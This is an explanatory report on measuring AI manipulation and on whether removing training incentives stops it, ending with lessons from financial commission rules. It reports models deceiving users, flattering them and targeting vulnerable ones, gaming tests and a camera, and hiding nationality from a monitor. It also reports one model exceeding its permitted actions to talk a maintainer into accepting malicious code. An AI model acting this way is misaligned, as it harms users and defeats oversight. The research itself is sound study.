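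Researchers have now run many such trials. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of the institute's work, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. AI systems can clearly change what people believe and do, and in short text chats they can do this better than human experts, but it is much harder to show that a change was for the worse.

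### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering decisions about public policy, finance and health in each of the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Participants first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies. In finance, they split a hypothetical $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they said which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

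- **Information cards.** Participants read a set of cards that favored one side. No AI was involved.
- **Non-explicit steering.** Participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to invent facts or deceive.
- **Explicit steering.** The model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

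Afterwards, participants marked their position again and could back it with money by donating part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra $1 on their chosen split of funds, or giving up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The group, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The table gives the share of eligible participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

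| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
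| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance. With explicit steering, the odds of a flip there were 3.4 times as high as with the cards, compared with 2.1 times in policy and 1.4 times in health. It also got people to stake money in finance, but the differences in donations and supplement purchases were too small to rule out chance.

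In health, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants found it repetitive and less helpful in that domain, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. But the health cards were also unusually effective. The researchers had presented them as reviews from focus groups, and 46% of the people whose views they argued against changed sides. Part of the gap between finance and health therefore comes from differences between the two sets of cards. The bank would have the same problem if it compared its assistant with a good price list in one branch and a bad one in another.

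Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit money but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. A trial that recorded only beliefs would have ranked the countries differently from one that recorded only spending.

These figures are hard to read as a measure of harm, mainly because neither fund was inherently the wrong choice. The researchers had the model promote the risky fund to some participants and the stable fund to others, and counted movement in either direction as success. The data therefore don't distinguish people who gave up a reckless bet because of sound arguments from people the model frightened out of a sensible one. Accordingly, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy. The study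 also had no group that talked to an impartial assistant, so the comparison with cards can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of a conversation simply being more absorbing than a card.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Comparing the two AI conditions comes closer to isolating manipulation, since both groups talked to a model with a hidden goal. The researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on other sources, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. With explicit steering, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these tactics, compared with 8.8% when the model had not been asked to use them.

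Across all three domains and four outcomes (the fourth was a non-monetary commitment, such as signing a petition), explicit steering did significantly better in only three of twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health. In policy, it won over 49% of opponents, compared with 46% without it, a difference well within chance, and donations were the same. If the tactics were what persuaded people, explicit steering should have changed many more minds. So the frequency of tactics, which the researchers call propensity, is an unreliable guide to efficacy, though the health results suggest that manipulative instructions do sometimes help.

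Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Participants were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting, in which case guilt would look ineffective even if it worked.

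The count of tactics is uncertain. A second language model did the counting, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but with ordinary raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Simulated participants would not have been a good replacement for real ones. When language models played the participants, the share of replies with tactics rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without. The simulations did include a useful extra condition, in which the model had no side to promote and was asked only to help. Tactics then appeared in 1.9% of replies.

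A developer who counts fewer manipulative tactics over time therefore can't conclude that users are safer from bad outcomes. The drop still shows that fewer users receive manipulative messages, which matters to anyone who thinks process harm is wrong in itself.

### Choices with a right answer

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included a clearly best option and an assistant with no hidden goal, both of which the Google DeepMind experiments lacked. The 233 participants considered either three purchases or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Someone choosing a fitness tracker saw one that met the stated needs and budget, one that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. For the emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the situation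 actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative one had a scoring system in its prompt: no points for getting the user to prefer the best option, 100 for a particular harmful option, and 50 for either of the remaining two. The third had the same scoring system plus a list of established psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

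| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The effect size for moves to harmful options was between 0.64 and 0.68 compared with the neutral assistant (Cohen's h, which compares two proportions). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The abstract gives slightly different percentages for purchases, but the effect sizes match those in the table.

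In the neutral column, more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to a harmful option after a conversation with an assistant that was meant to help. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed the full 61% to manipulation, rather than the 33 percentage points by which it exceeded the neutral result.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these choices, which fits the Google DeepMind result. Tactics may still matter, because the assistant without the list was also told to think about the user's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy, so it probably used tactics of its own.

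Asking people whether an assistant manipulated them would not have worked well. Among participants who made purchases, 87% found the manipulative assistant helpful. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, rising to 29% when the assistant had the list. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues' participants rated the model's helpfulness about 4.2 out of 5 in both versions of the policy experiment.

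Sabour's trial is good evidence that an outcome harm can be measured when experts can agree on the right choice. It provides little evidence of how often people suffer such harm in practice, because the participants were deciding for an imaginary customer with an imaginary budget, and the manipulative assistants had been told to mislead them.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Political opinions have no agreed right answer, but a trial can still check the factual claims a model uses to change them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK reported their agreement with a political statement before and after the experiment. Most talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no such conversation. The researchers then used a language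 model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

Some widely feared causes of persuasiveness had little effect. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point on the 100-point scale, and using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The training done after a model first learns from text could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

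Information mattered most. Models that had instructions to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This sounds like rational persuasion, and 81% of the claims were rated accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

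| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the reply that a trained model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | No clear change | +4.9 percentage points |

The instruction to use facts had a similar cost. It reduced the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

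The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they detected no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

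If false claims add nothing to the change in opinion, a safeguard that measures only how far opinions move won't detect them. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which roughly seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 checkable claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate. Checking the claims does reveal the false ones, although Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test how many false claims participants came to believe.

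### When changing a belief helps

The same ability can correct mistaken beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A language model summarized each belief in one statement, participants rated their confidence in it, and most then talked to a model that argued against it.

In the second of two experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, participants' average confidence in their theory fell 14.6 points, from 80.5% to 65.9%. In a control group that chatted with the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs, it fell 1.4 points. Of the participants who started out thinking their theory was more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking the opposite, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

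Whether lower confidence in a conspiracy theory is a benefit depends on whether the theory is true. If it is false, someone who goes from 80% to 66% confidence cuts their Brier loss (squared error) from 0.64 to about 0.44. If it is true, the same change raises the loss from 0.04 to about 0.12. Costello and colleagues note that some conspiracies are real. The rating scale records the same 14-point drop in both cases, so someone has to determine whether the theory is true before calling the change good or bad.

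Their first experiment went further and investigated *how* the AI changed people's minds, by altering one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
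| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference, though the experiment was designed to detect differences of about 6 points or more and could have missed smaller ones. Still, the effect mostly disappeared without the evidence and persisted when people knew what the AI was trying to do, as one would expect from rational persuasion.

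This method seems more useful for identifying manipulation than any single measure of belief change. The bank could tell some customers that the assistant is rewarded for sales, and remove the facts about repairs from the assistant's replies to others. If warranties sold just as well without the facts but stopped selling once customers knew about the reward, the bank would have strong evidence that the assistant wasn't persuading them with reasons. If sales instead stopped without the facts but held up once customers knew about the reward, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the assistant might still be presenting facts selectively.

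In the original trials, which the same three researchers published in 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the reduction in conspiracy beliefs had not faded two months later. Changes in political opinion faded more in Hackenburg's study, where 36% to 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The topics and participants differ too much to conclude that accurate arguments last longer than inaccurate ones, but both results show that some of the change measured minutes after a conversation may last for a month or more.

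### Harm in ordinary use

Researchers cannot ethically ruin participants' finances to test whether an AI could, so Akbulut and colleagues used small ostensible losses as a stand-in for larger ones, and Sabour and colleagues screened out people with mental or physical health conditions. These precautions are right, but they exclude the people and the stakes that matter most under the EU's AI Act. Behaviour with small stakes may not predict behaviour with large ones, since someone who risks a $1 bonus on a stranger's advice might be far more careful with their pension.

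Trials also miss rare harms. Suppose 1% of customers would choose a ruinous fund without the bank's assistant and 1.5% would choose it with the assistant. If a million customers used the assistant, 5,000 more of them would be ruined. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Google DeepMind study had roughly 1,100 per condition in each domain.

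The sessions are also short. Conversations in Hackenburg's study lasted nine minutes on average, while someone may talk to a companion chatbot every day for years. Gausen reports that in the AI Security Institute's longer studies, people sought an AI's company more over time but enjoyed it less. Researchers who ran only one session would have measured people's enjoyment without seeing these changes.

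Short trials can also exaggerate effects. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the hard part of persuasion is getting someone's attention, which researchers do by paying participants. This is a good reason to doubt that a political chatbot would move voters by ten points in a real campaign. It applies less to the bank's assistant, because customers who go to it for advice already give it their attention.

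Evidence from real use is thinner. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. Its overview a year later lists reports of extremist recruitment and influence operations that used AI, but these involve people who meant to do harm. One incident from the institute's testing is closer to unplanned manipulation. In summer 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge exceeded its permitted actions and used social engineering to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Such cases show that the behavior occurs, but not how common or effective it is.

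Records of real conversations could help estimate how often harms occur, but they don't show how users would have fared without the AI. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, paired research on emotional use of ChatGPT with a controlled trial that followed participants over time and can supply the missing comparison.

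Another solution is to take AI away from people who already use it. This also avoids the ethical problem, since the researchers don't expose anyone to a harm they weren't already facing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would have given to the AI.

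Most of these participants used AI mainly for productivity, and nothing in the result suggests that ChatGPT manipulated them. Their loneliness would still count as a harm under a safeguard that targets effects, even though ChatGPT would not have broken a rule about means or aims. The experiment also doesn't show what a developer should change, because it compares having an assistant with not having one, and participants may have been lonelier just because the assistant is useful.

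The bank could get a more specific answer by giving randomly chosen customers different versions of its assistant and tracking their spending, fees and complaints for several years. Companies already run such comparisons to increase sales. An outside tester can't run one without the bank's cooperation, and a regulator that wanted this evidence would have to require the bank to collect it.

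## Does removing an incentive prevent manipulation in trained models?

The bank would need years to learn how its assistant affects customers, but it can change the assistant's reward, retrain it and soon see whether it still invents deadlines. Researchers have run similar experiments. Some give a well-behaved model an incentive to manipulate and watch what it learns, while others block the incentive and check whether the manipulation stops.

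### Training on user approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle then repeated with the updated model.

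In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users gave low ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy-style setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those plans. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family learned them too.

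Since most real people probably don't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes implied that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that others made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a targeted user.

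A model can target people only if it can recognize them. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that a model trained on the satisfaction of a mix of users also learned to target users when it had access to their traits. Without that access, it became more likely to endorse everyone's conduct, including that of users who had explicitly asked for the opposite, even though it could still identify who was at fault.

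Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the users' ratings in place. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75%. This barely reduced the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on public benchmarks for safety. They then used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

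These experiments show what training on exploitable ratings can do, but they don't measure how many real people give such ratings. The researchers simulated the users, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a case closer to the bank's problem. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and training reinforced the pitches they chose. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across sales, election messages and social media posts, harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful.

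Sales rose only slightly, by about five pitches in every thousand for Qwen. After this training, Qwen's pitches beat the original model's in only 50.08% of contests. So the extra misrepresentation can't have produced many sales, and may have been a by-product of the training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

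OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The rollback removed all the changes together, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

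Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and their response led OpenAI to launch the update.

That trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good.

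OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This casts doubt on the idea that making systems short-sighted would prevent manipulation.

### Short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues tested in 2020 whether short-sightedness works. In their simplest game, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that considers only its present reward should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to get more later, as a recommender would if it showed people duller posts today to make them easier to predict tomorrow.

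Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected, as intended. When training repeatedly copied the best performers, the hidden incentive often returned and learners began to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes failed even without this copying. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, although its settings gave future rewards no weight. It tended to repeat its last choice, so it was often cooperating again when an earlier act of cooperation produced a reward, and it credited that reward to the later choice.

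As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the game, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought cooperation close to normal levels in the game, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where users' interests and the mix of users kept shifting. The bank therefore can't assume that a short-sighted training objective produces a short-sighted assistant, and has to test whether it does.

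### Penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) kept the long-term objective and added a penalty for shifting users' preferences. They simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever the recommender offers, and made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to keep engaged. A recommender trained on long-term engagement moved almost all users toward one of those tastes.

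The penalized recommender also earned reward for choosing items that users would have liked with their initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items. The table shows the average total over ten rounds by each standard.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
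| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept. The other two columns improved partly because the penalized recommender was trained on all three measures. Still, the short-sighted recommender did much worse in those columns, so short-sightedness alone did not protect users' tastes.

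A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from past choices and used it to simulate users while training a second penalized recommender. Evaluated with the true tastes, this recommender did almost as well as the first, scoring a total of 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05. However, real people's tastes are likely to change in more complicated ways than the simulated users' did, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

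### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

A short-sighted system can't plan, which makes it less useful. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets a human or other overseer supply the foresight instead:

1. The model takes one step, such as sending a message.
2. The overseer estimates how useful that step will be later, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adds this approval to any immediate reward and adjusts the model's tendency to take that step according to the sum.
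4. The model takes its next step. Nothing that happens from then on changes the credit for the earlier one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step includes all the rewards that follow, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, usually with less weight on later ones. With MONA, the credit is r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is the overseer's approval of that step. The model can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

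The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In a coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that bad code would pass. With MONA, it got less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. In a small grid world, a conventionally trained agent learned to block a camera so that it could collect its reward twice, while the MONA agent did the job once, as intended.

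The third environment comes closest to manipulation. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that penalized any discussion of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

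MONA rules out effective strategies when the overseer can't see why they work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they think monitoring is enough.

The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed decision model and based approval on how its decision turned out. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone. The bank would make the same mistake if it replaced its human overseer with a program that predicts sales from a draft message, because hurrying customers would again raise the assistant's reward.

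None of these tests involved persuading people, and MONA does not stop sycophancy. Liang and others have proposed nearly the opposite remedy for sycophancy, in which raters see the simulated consequences of a reply before they judge it. Farquhar and colleagues object that this hindsight can bring back multi-step schemes. A developer may therefore have to choose between better protection against sycophancy and better protection against multi-step schemes.

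### Imitation and instructions

All these methods change what training rewards, but a model can also copy bad behavior from text. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favor the kinds of answers raters prefer.

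By the end of the imitation stage of training, the models were on average as sycophantic as the finished models. On a test of how readily models validate users and accept their framing of a problem, scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84% during or before that stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This doesn't rule out incentives as a cause. Larger models that had already had preference training wrote many of the example answers. A small model may therefore copy habits that a larger one learned from being rewarded for winning approval, and removing the incentive from the small model's own training wouldn't prevent that.

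Researchers disagree about how much each training stage contributes to sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that before post-training (all training after the text-prediction stage), models rarely give up a correct answer when simply challenged, but afterwards they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of this disagreement comes from how studies measure sycophancy. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it was already unsure. Post-training mainly changes how firmly the model holds its answers.

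Instructions can also give a model a goal without any training. In *CogManip* (2026), telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer users toward an option, prolong the conversation or increase their dependence substantially changed its mix of manipulative tactics. But in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), merely mentioning incentives in a prompt had no effect on manipulation. If the bank instructs its AI to "get the customer to choose our fund", removing sales from the training reward may not prevent manipulation.

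### Approval and product metrics

If the bank corrects the instructions and removes sales from the reward, the reward still includes human approval, which can favor agreement over accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments about pairs of answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where the user was right.

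Raters' preference for agreeable answers depended heavily on the source of the ratings. When users made invalid moral claims, raters on an open website favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore weaken the incentive to agree with users by choosing raters and examples carefully, without giving up human feedback.

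Automated raters have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training. It used only questions on which a reward model had picked the right answer when no user expressed a view. All five still showed a significant tendency to reward agreement with users who were wrong, though this tendency was much weaker in the four newer models.

The incentive can also return through product metrics. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chat models whose developers want to increase engagement. The developers can't train on engagement directly, so they train other models to predict users' behavior from real conversations and add those predictions to the reward. They also use the predictions to judge new versions before release. A preference model supplies most of the reward, but anyone who inspected only that part would miss the incentive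 to keep people talking.

### Whether the fixes carry over

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behavior learned in one setting often spread to others, but the effects of recent attempts to reduce sycophancy have not spread as easily.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested a fix that removes a small part of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the fix left excessive praise of users' work almost unchanged (49.4 before, 49.9 after) and reduced emotional validation only from 88 to 83. A prompt that warned against sycophancy cut the praise to 25.3, but validation rose to 92. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested adding a signal inside a model during training and removing it afterwards. This made the model less sycophantic, but the model did not consistently refuse harmful requests more often.

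*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) had more success by labeling the incentive instead of removing it. The researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with users about sums, and told it each time how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The training included only moderately to highly suggestible evaluators, yet the model did best when the label described a strict one, which it had not seen in training. The method therefore transferred to new conditions, but the task was only one-digit addition.

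### How much an incentive adds

El and Zou measured the same models before and after training on audience choices, so their figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a behavior comes from a particular incentive. The last column gives the increase in each behavior as a share of its final rate.

| Model and behavior | Before | After | Share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 58% |
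| Qwen: misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 36% |
| Qwen: populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 30.01% | 11% |
| Llama: misrepresentation in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5% |
| Llama: disinformation in social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | None (it fell) |

Both models had already been through their developers' own training, so the "before" figures may include the effects of earlier incentives. Even so, the incentive seems to explain nearly all of the lying in Williams and colleagues' booking task, but little of another behavior.

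The bank could make the same comparison by training one version of the assistant with the sales reward and one without, then counting false deadlines in both and in the model it started from. If only the version trained with the reward produces them, removing the reward is probably enough to prevent that tactic. If all three do, the bank should look at the sales copy in the training data and at the instructions it gives the assistant.

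## What commission rules in financial advice show about targeting incentives

The bank can train one assistant with the sales reward and one without, and compare them. Financial regulators have tried something similar with human advisers, who often earned their living from the companies whose products they recommended. Suppose a client has €50,000 to invest. One fund charges 0.3% a year and pays the adviser nothing, while another charges 1.8% and pays a 3% commission. The adviser earns €1,500 by recommending the second fund. If both funds grow by 5% a year before fees, the client will have about €31,000 less after 20 years in the second fund than in the first. A scrupulous adviser may still recommend the first fund, but the commission rewards recommending the second, whatever the adviser's motives.

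### Bans, disclosure and duties

A ban on commissions targets the incentive. The UK's Retail Distribution Review, which mostly took effect at the end of 2012, stopped product providers from paying commission to investment advisers, so clients now pay for advice themselves. The Netherlands and Australia introduced bans at about the same time, though Australia's, part of its Future of Financial Advice reforms, left out most life insurance.

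Disclosure rules leave the incentive in place but require advisers to tell clients about it, in the hope that clients will treat the advice with more caution. This makes the influence less covert.

A conduct duty also leaves the commission in place but restricts what the adviser may do to earn it. Under Regulation Best Interest, a US rule in force since 2020, brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment and must not put their own interests first. Such a duty is closest to a rule about means, although to enforce it a regulator has to judge whether the recommendation was reasonable for that customer.

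The European Union combines these approaches. Its existing rules bar advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions, but let other advisers keep them under certain conditions. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes agreement on the Retail investment Strategy* (2025), negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new package on December 18, 2025. The member states endorsed the final text on June 5, 2026, and sent it to the Parliament for approval, according to *EU Member States endorse Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) by EFAMA, the fund industry's association.

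PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Retail investment package* summarizes the member states' negotiating position, which let each country keep or adopt its own ban on commissions and promised a review of the commission rules after five years. Much of the final package concerns investment products rather than commissions. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, a law firm's summary, describes "value for money" tests in which firms compare a product with similar ones or with a regulator's benchmark. Such a test can flag an expensive fund even if nobody earned a commission for selling it.

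### After the UK ban

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned an early assessment from the consultancy Europe Economics. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reports that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of those that had paid little or nothing rose. Part of this change came abruptly, around when the commission ban took effect, and the growth of online investment platforms could not fully explain it. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. The ban probably caused much of the shift, given the timing, although there was no comparison group of advisers who kept their commissions.

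The benefit to clients is less clear, because advisers raised their own charges for at least some of them. In 2014 the consultants could not say whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reported that clients paid an average of 2.4% of their investment for initial advice, then about 1.9% a year for ongoing advice and the investments themselves. Services that charged 1% a year for ongoing advice were not noticeably different from those that charged 0.5%, and many clients didn't know what they were paying.

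The ban left advisers with another incentive. Most charge a percentage of the money invested, so an adviser who charges 0.8% earns £800 a year from a client with £100,000. If the client asks whether to use the money to pay off a mortgage, the adviser loses £800 a year by saying yes. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice placed more than 90% of new customers in ongoing arrangements, and the FCA worried that some customers were paying for a service they didn't need. The bank would have the same kind of problem after it stopped rewarding the assistant for purchases, because customer ratings would still be part of the reward.

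Evidence on the quality of advice is mixed. In a 2016 review, the FCA judged 93.1% of the advice suitable. But when it examined advice to people who wanted to leave pension schemes that guarantee an income, the advice was clearly suitable in only 60% of the 2018 cases and appeared unsuitable in 17%. The in-depth part of this work covered the 85 firms most active in such transfers, so these figures don't describe the whole market. The reformers had also expected clients to keep their investments longer once advisers no longer earned commission, but the rate at which customers let products lapse hardly changed. The lapse data covers only some insurance products, several of which had become less popular.

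### People left without advice

Critics of commission bans often warn that people with modest savings will lose access to advice. The consultants' 2014 report, which the FCA published with its review, distinguishes people who never look for advice, people who look but decide it isn't worth the price (which the ban made visible), and people who would pay but whom firms don't want as clients. The consultants thought the ban had probably enlarged the last two groups, though not by much. Banks had also stopped offering advice in their branches, for several reasons, and this probably enlarged the first group.

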